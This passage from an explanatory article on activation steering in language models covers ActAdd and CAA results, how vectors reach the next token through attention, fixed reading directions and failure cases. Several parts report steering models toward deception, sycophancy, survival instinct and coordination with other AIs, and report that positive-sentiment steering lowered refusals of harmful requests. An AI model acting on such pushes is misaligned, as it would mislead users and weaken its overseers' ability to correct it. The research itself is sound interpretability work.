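Later studies that scored whole answers found much larger losses. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits, public figures, and faults such as deception. Each vector was the mean difference in activations between answers to prompts that encouraged the behaviour and answers to prompts that discouraged it. They added the vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1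 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when a model was prompted to adopt the behaviour. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The paper reports that steered models often ignored the user's question and only expressed the behaviour, or became repetitive.

These averages cover all trials, though, including those with coefficients too high for practical use, so they are a poor guide to coherence at the best setting. Coherence fell steadily as the coefficient grew, nearly reaching zero at the top of the range. If it had fallen in a straight line from 88 without steering to 0 at a coefficient of 20, it would have averaged about 42 over coefficients 1 to 20. An average of 49.3 is therefore compatible with quite readable text at low coefficients, where most behaviours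 were also expressed most strongly.

Using one layer for all 50 behaviours probably lowered the scores as well, and the authors say that other layers might have suited some behaviours better. Success varied a lot. Steering scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model, but only 51.4 for impersonating public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. The quality of the vector mattered too. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients before the text collapsed, as one would expect if averaging removes accidental differences. (The paper's reporting is a little loose. It counts 2,000 examples in total, but 200 for each of 50 behaviours would make 10,000.)

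### Incoherent answers with good benchmark scores

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared several of the usual measures. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas. Three were harmful (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and three mostly concerned manner (humorous, passionate and a "loser"). They added each vector at every token of the response and had GPT-4.1-mini rate coherence. They report that its ratings agreed with those of human readers.

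As they increased the strength, coherence collapsed, and it collapsed sooner when they pushed the model toward a persona than when they pushed it back toward neutral. The other measures mostly failed to show this in Qwen2.5-7B:

- MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5 per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the answers had already disintegrated.
- Perplexity under the unsteered model rose about equally in both directions, although coherence did not fall equally.
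- IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, declined modestly and missed the early stage of the collapse.

Perplexity followed coherence more closely in Llama 3.1 8B, so it has some use as a measure, but it can't be relied on to detect a loss of coherence. MMLU scores may have held up because the answers are so short that a vector added at each response token has little opportunity to degrade them.

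The judge's scores are also biased, because its definition of coherence includes the absence of hallucinations. A model successfully steered to hallucinate must therefore lose points. Bas and Novak's relevance scores have the same problem, since their judge lowers them for hallucinations and digressions. This bias can't explain the collapse for a humorous or passionate persona, but it makes the averages over all personas somewhat understate the quality of the writing.

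Izawa and colleagues also found a way to reduce the loss of coherence. An attention block consists of many heads that work in parallel. In each model, they picked three heads in one layer that seemed to produce the personas and added vectors only to those heads' outputs. They then compared how strongly each method could express a persona while keeping coherence at 80 or more. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 17.8 when they added the vector to the residual stream after the feedforward block and 60.7 when they used the three heads. Using the heads worked best in 20 of 24 comparisons across both models. Izawa and colleagues' explanation, still a hypothesis, is that adding to the residual stream also amplifies material unrelated to the persona. The result suggests that much of the incoherence comes from how the vector is added rather than from humour itself.

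### Why the newer results look worse

The early and later studies differ in many ways, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. ActAdd modifies a few positions at the front of the prompt once, while Izawa and colleagues add the vector again at every token of the answer. With repeated addition, a slightly odd sentence becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the vector also steers the next sentence. Oddities can't build up this way in the wedding test, because the model only predicts sentences written by people.

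Another difference is that Turner and colleagues kept the combinations that worked, whereas Bas and Novak started with a list of behaviours and kept all the results.

The quality of the unsteered text is another factor. GPT-2-XL's unsteered text is often so poor that steering can't make it much less sensible. In one unsteered sample, the Eiffel Tower "is also known as the Arc de Triomphe", and another equates $1,000 per year with $1,000 per month. A modern chat model normally gives an orderly answer, so steering can do far more damage, and a judge that reads the whole answer will notice it. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

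Steered text stays fluent only under some conditions. Adding a mild vector at the front of the prompt in GPT-2-XL's middle layers affects fluency least, and the model still predicts unrelated text about as well as before. A vector strong enough to reverse the sentiment of a review usually leaves the text readable but noticeably less natural, with perplexity one and a half to three times as high. When a vector is added throughout a chat model's answer, the text stays fluent only at low strengths, and the answer as a whole can stop making sense even while benchmark scores remain good. Still, all of these models have a usable range of strengths, although their training was not meant to provide one.

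## Where in the text the vector is added, and how it reaches the next word

In most ActAdd demonstrations, the vector never touches the position that produces the next word. In the "Love" minus "Hate" example, the texts line up like this just before layer 6:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered prompt | marker | I | hate | you | because |
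| Added five times | marker | Love | space | | |
| Subtracted five times | marker | H | ate | | |
| Does the stream change? | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The vector is added at positions 1 and 2, but the model predicts the next word at position 4, so any information about love in the vector can reach that prediction only through attention.

Each attention head at "because" works as follows. It multiplies the stream at "because" by a learned matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies the stream at each position j, up to and including "because", by two other matrices to get a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The match between query and key decides how much weight the position gets, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

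output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the number of entries in a key.

Changing the stream at "hate" changes the key and value computed there. The new key alters how strongly "because" attends to that position, and the new value alters the information it receives from there. Layer 6 can therefore move some of the vector's content to "because" immediately, and each of the 41 layers after it can move more. Each word the model then writes starts from its ordinary embedding but can also attend to the altered positions, so a single addition near the start can influence the whole continuation.

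This route probably helps keep the text fluent. The stream at "because" enters layer 6 unchanged by steering, so it still reflects that the last word was "because" and that a clause should follow. The vector's content then arrives mixed with other context, as any earlier word's content does. This reasoning is based on the architecture, because Turner and colleagues did not trace which heads carry the vector's content forward.

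### The vector lands on "hate"

The steered prompt's one hostile word, "hate", is at position 2. If the vector is about as long as the activation it is added to, as "Anger" minus "Calm" was, then at a coefficient of 5 it makes up most of layer 6's input at that position. The text may become friendlier partly because the vector outweighs "hate". The example in which a death threat turned into a compliment has the same problem, because its vector covers "I want to kill" and the difference between "praise" and "hurt" is added at "kill".

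Overwriting can't explain everything. By layer 6, attention has had six layers to copy information about "hate" to "you" and "because", and the addition doesn't change those copies. Overwriting a hostile word also doesn't explain why the model writes "I want to be with you forever". Vectors also work when they cover nothing relevant. "Anger" minus "Calm" covers "I think" in the prompt "I think you're", and the continuations turn abusive. In one wedding test, described below, the vector covered only a blank space.

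It is still unclear how much overwriting contributes to the love example. One test would be to add a random vector of the same length at "I" and "hate". Another would be to put a few neutral words in front of the prompt, so that the love vector is no longer added at "hate". Turner and colleagues report neither test. They did add random vectors to "I think you're", which left the text about as coherent as before, but that prompt has no hostile word to overwrite.

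### Front, middle or end

The team tested whether position matters for a wedding vector. They subtracted the activations for a space from those for "wedding" and added the result before layer 6, with a coefficient of 1, at one of three places in "I went up to my friend and said". Since the marker's activation cancels in the subtraction, each placement changes only one position. They sampled 100 completions for each placement and counted words such as "bride" and "married".

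| Placement | Wedding words per completion | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.70 | coherent |
| Middle | 0.81 | coherent |
| End | 0.87 | often broken where the completion begins |

The team concluded that later placement has a stronger effect, but the counts of wedding words are weak evidence for this, and the broken text is a clearer result. The average counts for front and end placement differ by only 0.17, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.13 if wedding words occurred independently. They also tend to cluster, which makes the averages noisier still.

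To see what goes wrong, the team compared the model's predictions at "said" with and without the vector added there, this time with a coefficient of 4. Without the vector, the top five tokens were mostly punctuation that could open a quotation. With it, they were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". "I went up to my friend and said party" makes no sense, but a reader of the results pointed out that these words follow naturally from "wedding". The later layers seem to process the position as if its word were "wedding" and predict what would come after it.

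Adding the vector at the front and adding it at the last position may differ mainly in how the sampler uses the resulting predictions. The model makes a prediction at every position, and the one at an altered "I" is probably odd too, but it does no harm because the prompt already supplies the next word. At the last position, the odd prediction becomes part of the text. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't have time to recover from an addition at the last position, but a vector at the front is added before the same layer, with the same 42 layers still to run.

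Changing the last position doesn't always break the text. In the conspiracy demonstration, the tokens of "Bush did 9/11 because" seem to cover the whole of "Barack Obama was born in", including the final "in". The continuation, "a secret CIA prison", is still grammatical. The coefficient was 1 there too, so the later layer (23) or the content of the vector probably explains the difference.

### Why CAA needs another explanation

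Panickssery and colleagues add the CAA vector throughout the answer, so nearly every word comes from a stream that the vector has changed directly. ActAdd's text may be fluent partly because its last position is untouched, but that can't explain why CAA's text is fluent.

One possible explanation is that the vectors contain different information. "Wedding" minus a space is the difference between two words, so it includes whatever the model uses to predict what follows "wedding". The prompts used to compute a CAA vector differ only in an answer letter, so apart from any leftover difference between A and B, the vector should contain little about which word occupies a position. It could then shift the behaviour without making the current word look like a different one. Adding both kinds of vector at the same position and layer, scaled to the same length, would test this conjecture directly.

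Adding the same vector everywhere also disturbs attention less than one might expect. Suppose the addition changes every value by the same amount u. A head's weights, wⱼ, sum to 1, so its output becomes

Σ wⱼ(vⱼ + u) = Σ wⱼvⱼ + u

The head passes on u in full, whichever positions it attends to. A shift that is the same for every key changes every score by the same amount, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. But this calculation omits layer normalisation and the position-dependent rotation that many models apply to keys. The queries also shift, which can change the weights. CAA also doesn't add the vector at the prompt's positions, so the shift isn't the same at every position.

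In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on the route such a vector takes. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics when added throughout the text. They then took the vector that enters just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fed it to only some parts of that layer. When they added it after the attention block, it kept over half of its gain in accuracy. Adding it to the values of one particular head supplied the rest of the gain, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys did little. The vector worked mainly through the feedforward block and the unembedding at its own position, and depended little on changing where the heads attend. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector kept about 70 per cent of its gain when it bypassed attention, but no single head accounted for the rest.

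So a vector can reach the next word without passing through other positions. The experiment doesn't show that CAA vectors mostly work this way, because its vectors were trained and only one layer was left to process them. CAA vectors are usually added before the middle of the model, so attention has many more layers in which to spread them to other positions.

Using one vector for all positions is also a simplification. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate change for each position. The changes at different positions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294, where 1 means the same direction. Changes within the prompt resembled each other more than they resembled changes within the answer.

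The usable strength depends on placement too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest multipliers that its experiments used with mean-difference vectors:

| Positions changed | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The researchers chose these limits for their experiments and did not measure where the model breaks down. The limits still suggest that a model tolerates a much stronger vector in its own answer than across the whole prompt. ActAdd changes only a few prompt positions and leaves the rest for the model to use when producing later words, so its results don't show that changing the prompt is generally safer.

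### Does the vector just insert extra words?

The "said party" result suggests that steered text may stay fluent simply because the model treats the vector as an extra word in the prompt. Models often see misplaced words in training, so fluent output would not be very surprising in that case. One of the wedding demonstrations also suggests this explanation. The team made a vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus its negation and added it before layer 20. GPT-2-XL then wrote "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot in this book", which repeats a phrase from a prompt used to make the vector.

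Adding a prompt's embeddings to an empty residual stream before layer 0, with a coefficient of 1, is the same as prompting, so the explanation is true by definition in this extreme case.

The transplants of "Anger" minus "Calm" into layer 20, described earlier, count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If the words themselves caused the steering, their embeddings should have been enough. Even the layer-2 difference depended on the prompt. It sometimes produced anger with "I think you're a" but had little effect with "I think you're", whereas the normal vector worked with both.

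These results don't rule out a subtler version, in which the vector resembles what layer 20 would receive if the model had read an extra "Anger" and processed it for 20 layers. A raw embedding doesn't have the form that layer 20 normally receives. It is also short compared with the residual stream at that layer, and the team don't report scaling it up as they did the layer-2 difference.

They also compared the wedding vector with an actual extra word. In one condition they put "weddings" in front of each test sentence. In the other they put a space in front and added the vector at the space, before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. Both versions were equally long, and the vector didn't cover any word of the sentence. The perplexity ratios were:

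| | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added at a space | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" typed in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Both helped with the wedding sentences. But typing the word made the tokens of unrelated sentences about 12 per cent less likely on average, while the vector had almost no effect on them. Adding this vector at layer 16 is therefore not equivalent to typing the word. (The comparison doesn't show that steering is better than prompting. As the team point out, someone who wanted text about weddings would ask for it in a proper sentence.)

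The result may depend on the layer. A typed word is present from layer 0, so it can affect every later position in all 48 layers. The vector is added after 16 layers, when the model has already processed much of the sentence at the other positions. Adding the vector before about layer 9 also made the model worse at predicting unrelated sentences. The comparison is good evidence against the extra-word explanation at layer 16, but weaker evidence for the love example, the best-known demonstration, which uses layer 6.

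Turner and colleagues also use their vector for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome to argue that the model isn't just copying injected tokens. Their prompt has "eiffel tower" in lower case, while the steered text has "Eiffel Tower", which splits into different tokens. This is weak evidence, because one of the unsteered samples also capitalises the name.

There is also a theoretical reason not to dismiss the hypothesis. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that changing an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose a head gives an existing token a weight of 1 and reads the value 2 from it, and would give an extra token a weight of 3 and read the value 10. Together they contribute a weight of 4 with an average value of 8. Changing the existing token to have a weight of 4 and a value of 8 gives the same output without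 the extra token. To set the weight separately from the value, there must be a direction in which changing the activation alters the key's match with the query but not the value.

The proof covers one attention head in one layer and holds all other activations fixed. The required change depends on the prompt and on which position is attending. For other positions, the error can grow in proportion to the distance between their queries and the set of queries for which the match is exact. Matching several heads at once may be impossible. The paper's main text describes the constructed changes as "highly correlated" with ordinary mean-difference vectors, but its appendix describes them as only partially aligned. Steering could therefore partly imitate the effect of an extra word, but the proof doesn't show that ActAdd vectors do this.

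Sinii and colleagues found a vector that acts much like a word added to the answer rather than to the prompt. They add it after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it can only make some output tokens more likely. It mainly raises the chance that the answer begins with "To". When the researchers put "To" at the end of each prompt and used no vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

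### Steering one token, or half of them

Zhu and Zhu also tested how long steering needs to last. Their method, prefix steering, adds a mean-difference vector at the final prompt token, or at that token and the next four, and then stops. They tested it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and putting the final answer to a maths problem in a given format. Prefix steering often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and it reduced accuracy on exam and maths questions less.

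This seems to conflict with the broken text GPT-2-XL produced when the vector was at the end of the prompt. But for the first three tasks, Zhu and Zhu averaged over 100 positive and 100 negative examples, which should remove most of what is specific to any one word. They also tuned the layer and strength, and kept only settings that preserved at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's benchmark score. They report no perplexity, so their evidence about fluency is indirect. It is slightly stronger because they instructed the judge model not to count unintelligible answers as successes.

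Steering a single token might have a lasting effect through the words it produces or through the altered activation itself. In one example, the steered model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. Once "Sorry" is in the text, a refusal is likely even without further steering. This explanation is less convincing for the format of a maths answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning. In that case, later positions may be drawing on the altered activation at the end of the prompt, as they do in ActAdd. Zhu and Zhu leave the question open. One could test it by giving the unsteered model the steered opening and checking whether it continues in the same way.

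They do derive a rule for trading the number of steered positions against strength. Adding a vector with strength λ at several positions has roughly the same effect on a head as adding it at one of them with strength

β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered positions) / (attention weight on the one position)

If four positions get equal attention, adding the vector at only one of them takes four times the strength to match adding it at all four. Among the strengths tested in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, this value gave the closest match to adding the vector everywhere. The rule covers the output of attention, not which option gives better text.

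*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steers random tokens instead, adding the vector at each token with probability p. The paper mistakenly lists ActAdd among the methods that steer every token. Its vectors come from sparse autoencoder features rather than prompt differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them. For fear and sadness, about 70 per cent of tokens had to be steered to get three quarters of the full effect.

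They also tried steering only an opening stretch of text. In Gemma 2 2B, steering a 32-token opening window, which covered 27 per cent of all tokens, lowered toxicity by 0.230, while steering a random 29 per cent lowered it by 0.193. This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that early steering has a large effect, although random selection did better in several other comparisons.

Fluency improved as the share of steered tokens fell. In the toxicity test on Gemma, repetition and perplexity (measured with GPT-2) fell steadily with that share. Some of the improvement came from steering less overall, because the strength at each steered token stayed the same. When the researchers tuned the strength separately for each share, the best strength tended to be higher when they steered fewer tokens.

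All their reported runs also rescale each altered stream to its original length, limit how far it can go in the vector's direction, and penalise repeated words. In a test on Gemma, these three safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to roughly a third. Even with them, a published sample with half its tokens steered toward fear contains the phrase "something I going to tell me going to be okay".

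## Why one direction works on many prompts, and when it does not

Attention can carry a steering vector to the next word in any text. That alone doesn't explain why one vector, such as "love" minus "hate", should have a similar effect on many prompts, since it is added to different activations each time.

The main explanation is that the later layers measure a given property along one fixed direction, whatever the text.

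### A fixed reading direction

Most of what a block does with its input begins with dot products. To take the dot product of two vectors, multiply them number by number and add up the results. Each query, key, value and feedforward unit starts from the dot product of the normalised stream with some fixed, learned vector. Suppose that one such vector, r, measures how loving the text is. The reading for an activation h is h · r. After steering with a vector v and a coefficient c, it becomes

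(h + cv) · r = h · r + c(v · r)

The last term doesn't contain h, so steering raises the reading by the same amount for every prompt, including prompts nobody considered when making v.

In a made-up example with three numbers per activation, the reading direction r is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the steering vector v is (3, 4, 2), and the coefficient is 2. Since v · r is 5, steering raises every reading by 2 × 5 = 10.

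| Prompt | Activation | Reading | Reading after steering | Share of length before | Share of length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | (−5, 0, 3) | −3.0 | 7.0 | −51% | 66% |
| Neutral | (2, −1, 7) | 0.4 | 10.4 | 5% | 68% |
| Friendly | (1, 3, −9) | 3.0 | 13.0 | 31% | 93% |

The last two columns account for layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a block reads it. The block therefore responds to the reading as a share of the vector's length. All three readings still rise on this measure, but by different amounts, with the hostile prompt's rising most.

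The steering vector only needs a positive dot product with r, so it can also point partly in other directions. The 2 at the end of v is a side effect that doesn't change this reading. Two vectors can therefore raise the same reading while being almost at right angles to each other. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with r and they otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. This may help to explain an odd result from Braun, whose vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 when they came from different prompt formats, although they steered about equally well.

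Aryan Bhatt, who gave Turner and colleagues feedback on their work, summarised the result without assuming anything about r. With f again standing for the first six layers and g for the rest,

g(f("Love") − f("Hate") + f(x))

gives an output similar to g(f(x)) but more loving, for a broad class of inputs x. This would be easy to understand if g were linear, because g of a sum would then be the sum of the separate outputs. But g is far from linear. The argument from a fixed reading direction needs much less. Only the reading has to be linear, and the model can do something complicated with it afterwards.

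### Directions the model uses

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent properties as directions. Park and colleagues formalized it in 2023, but the observation is older. In word2vec, a 2013 program that gives each word a single vector, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that models represent some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Directions also differ in how consistent they are across contexts, how reliably moving further along them encodes more of the property, and how little they affect other properties. A vector works on many prompts only if the same direction applies across contexts, and its coefficient is useful only if moving further along that direction produces more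 of the property.

Researchers already had plenty of evidence that they could read properties of a text from directions in a model's activations. For example, they train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from an activation whether a text is positive. A successful probe only shows that the information is present. The model may never use it, or the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies positive text. Turner and colleagues argue that steering is stronger evidence because researchers change the activation and observe how the output changes.

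In work that Braun reviews, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used probes to read the state of the board from the activations of a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The probes' directions also worked for steering. When the team added or subtracted them, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board.

Models also seem to use this kind of vector addition themselves. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model produces Warsaw from Poland partly because a feedforward block adds a particular vector. When they added the same vector in an unrelated context, it turned China into Beijing.

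### Two vectors at once

If the readings are linear, the effects of two vectors should add up. Adding v₁ and v₂ raises the reading along r₁ by v₁ · r₁ + v₂ · r₁, so v₂ interferes with v₁'s effect on that reading only to the extent that v₂ points along r₁.

Turner and colleagues combined two vectors, adding "Love" minus "Hate" before layer 6 and "wedding" minus a space before layer 15, each with a coefficient of 5. The combination made continuations of "I hate you because" more loving and continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" more about weddings. The team say that combining vectors works some of the time and that their tests were brief. The results show that neither vector stopped the other from working. They don't show that the two can produce a single text that is both loving and about weddings, because each effect appeared on a different prompt.

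Their earlier experiments are more convincing. They used a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. To make a "cheese vector", they subtracted the network's activations on a maze without cheese from those on the same maze with cheese. They made another vector for the top-right corner by comparing mazes with and without an extended path to it. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network ignore the cheese, and adding the corner vector drew it toward the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. The vectors also largely worked in mazes that had not been used to make them.

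But adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had little effect. Adding a vector should change a linear reading by as much as subtracting it does, so the asymmetry must come from how the network responds to that reading. Perhaps a network already heading for the cheese can't head for it much more.

When Subramani, Suresh and Peters searched for a vector that would produce a given sentence, different starting points led them to different vectors. The average of these vectors also produced the sentence. If the working vectors had been scattered, unrelated points, their average would probably have failed.

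### Adding only part of a vector

Turner and colleagues also tested adding only some of a vector's 1,600 entries. They subtracted the activations for a space from those for "wedding", multiplied the difference by 4, and added only the first n% of its entries to the stream before layer 6. For each value of n and each of six prompts, they sampled 100 completions and counted the wedding-related words.

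If a vector's length is spread evenly over its entries, the first half still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the whole. The dot product with r is a sum with one term per entry, so the first 70 per cent of the entries should supply roughly 70 per cent of the total. Alex Turner had expected adding only part of the vector to fail, with a probability of about 75 per cent, because he thought half a vector would point in a completely different direction.

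For five of the six prompts, wedding words appeared only when the team added at least 60 per cent of the entries. Above that threshold, they became more common roughly in line with the share added. The threshold is consistent with a reading that grows steadily, because a small increase may not be enough to make weddings a likely topic in, for example, a text about diet trends.

The sixth prompt was "I went up to my friend and said". Its wedding words appeared earlier, which makes sense because news for a friend could easily be about a wedding. They peaked at 70 per cent, where there were more of them than with the full vector. The text at the peak was still coherent. In one sample, the narrator says "I'm gonna get married" and the friend calls him crazy.

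Nobody has explained the peak. The team thought it might mean that wedding information is concentrated in particular entries of the stream. The last 30 per cent of the vector might then lower the reading. But r is supposed to be the same for all prompts, so the other five should show a similar drop. Alternatively, too high a reading might make wedding words less frequent, and this prompt might reach that point first because it needs the smallest push. The other prompts might then peak at higher coefficients.

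### The same vector under different instructions

The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues have to transfer further than this, because they come from the activation on an answer letter in a multiple-choice question but also steer open-ended answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it "a great idea" with the sycophancy vector added, and warned about sugar and calories with the vector subtracted. According to GPT-4's ratings, adding or subtracting the vectors moved open-ended answers in the intended direction for all seven behaviours.

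Panickssery and colleagues also compared the vectors with the model's activations on individual tokens. Braun reports that a high cosine similarity predicted that the behaviour was present at that token. A vector that steers a behaviour therefore also helps to locate it in text, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses the similarity.

A more direct test of whether a vector gives every prompt the same push is to change the prompt and measure the push again. Panickssery and colleagues did this by using a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's question, to ask Llama 2 13B Chat for either the behaviour or its opposite. The table gives the average probability, over 50 held-out questions, of the answer that shows the behaviour, both without steering and with the vector added at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1.

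| Behaviour | No system prompt | Prompt asks for the behaviour | Prompt asks for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.43 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.68 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 → 0.66 | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.78 | 0.26 → 0.54 |
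| Sycophancy | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Refusal | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.74 → 0.83 |

The vector raised the probability in 17 of the 21 cases. For survival instinct, the gain was between 0.26 and 0.28 under all three conditions, as expected with a fixed reading direction. For corrigibility, the gain fell from 0.26 without a system prompt to 0.06 when the prompt asked for the opposite behavior. The drop can't be a ceiling effect, because the probability started at only 0.53. Apparently a contrary instruction can block much of the vector's effect.

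Adding the vector slightly lowered sycophancy in multiple-choice answers in all three conditions, although the paper says CAA consistently steers such answers for every behaviour. Subtracting it also lowered sycophancy, from 0.63 to 0.56 without a system prompt, even though the vector worked on open-ended answers.

Further training can also change the effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the refusal questions, adding the refusal vector lowered its refusal score.

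### A different property, or a different author?

The vector might work by changing the model's representation of the text's author. Language models are trained to predict text written by people, and knowing what kind of person is writing helps predict what comes next. If so, adding "Love" minus "Hate" would make the model continue the text as an affectionate author would.

The conspiracy demonstration fits this fairly well. The steered text says that Obama was born in a CIA prison, then that he is the reason ISIS is still alive and Hillary Clinton lost the election. The contrast pair mentions only Bush and 9/11, but a single author drawn to conspiracy theories could plausibly make all of these claims. A general "conspiracy" feature could also produce them, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

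The idea that the model infers an author is also compatible with linear readings, because later layers could read the author's character along a fixed direction. It would mainly change which side effects to expect, since the vector would also encourage other things that such authors tend to write, even if they had nothing to do with the contrast pair. Braun mentions a finding by Zou and colleagues (2023) that steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A cheerful, obliging author might behave like this, but the same result would follow if the directions for sentiment and refusal overlapped.

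Turner and colleagues warn against assuming that the model has a "wedding" direction just because the steered text seems more about weddings to a reader. The same caution applies to any name for a steering vector.

### Pairs that failed

Turner suggests that a vector would bring out a behaviour strongly if the weights already contain what the behaviour needs, some direction engages the behaviour without disturbing much else, and two prompts exist that differ mainly along that direction. When a vector fails, it is often hard to tell which of these conditions is missing.

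The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector had little effect when the team wrote the two words in lower case. They checked whether the lower-case vector was too short, but its length relative to the prompt's activation was comparable to that of the capitalized vector, which had worked. This ratio started above 1, peaked near 1.4 and declined to about 0.3 in the last layers.

A vector's length is a poor guide to its effect because the reading depends on v · r. A vector of length 10 adds 5 to the reading if its cosine with r is 0.5, but only 0.5 if its cosine is 0.05. The two pairs may also differ in how much of the prompt they change. GPT-2 splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er" and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m", so their difference covers two positions, while the lower-case pair seems to cover only one. The team did not test this explanation.

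They also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write French. They tried adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. The model continued the prompt "I want to kill you because" in English, then wrote "The 'appelle' is a mare" and "The 'appell' is a donkey". The vector had evidently carried over a piece of a French word, but not the instruction to write in French. A reader of the results later got French-like text by using half-translated sentences, so the choice of prompts was probably part of the problem. GPT-2-XL may also be too poor at French for any vector to make it write much of the language.

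Small changes in the prompts' wording can also matter. The vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked at a coefficient of 10, but vectors built from several slight variations of its prompts worked much less well, and the team could not say why.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In these failures, the vectors hardly work at all. A vector can also work on average but fail on many individual prompts, which an average over 50 questions would not show.

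In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat and found that steering made the wanted answer less likely on a considerable share of inputs. According to Braun's summary, behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in the behaviour or its dataset. Steering had smaller effects when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already tended to show the behaviour.

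Braun then looked for the cause, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the same datasets, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about one behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, Braun made a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, at layer 13 with a multiplier of 1. The measure was

m = score of the wanted answer − score of the opposite answer

where the scores are the numbers that the model turns into probabilities. If steering lowers m for a question, that question has moved the wrong way. The model may still choose the same answer, but it has become less inclined to choose the wanted one.

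About a third of all test questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. On the six datasets that were easiest to steer, m rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on the prompt format used to make the vectors. This typically multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by between 8 and 23. On the six hardest datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and with some formats the average change was negative.

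These numbers are a serious problem for the simplest linear account. If m depended on the activation only through one fixed reading direction, steering would change m by the same amount for every question, so the share of questions moving the wrong way would be either 0 or 100 per cent. Layer normalisation would usually change the size of the effect but not its sign. So in most of these datasets, either the relevant direction changes from question to question or the vector also affects something else.

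Confounded pairs can produce this pattern. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to m through the behaviour itself but also shifts m by 1 point toward answer A. Then m rises by 1.5 when A is the wanted answer and falls by 0.5 when B is. If each is wanted equally often, m falls on half the questions even though it rises on average. The letter preferences that Tan and colleagues found would have this effect.

### What predicts success

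Braun found two properties of the activations that predict which datasets are steerable. The first is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the average of these vectors, which is the steering vector. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

The differences from individual prompt pairs agree poorly in direction, so they partly cancel when averaged into a steering vector. A single pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even in the most steerable datasets, most of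 the difference between a pair's two prompts isn't along the shared direction.

The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the activations for wanted answers from those for opposite answers. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

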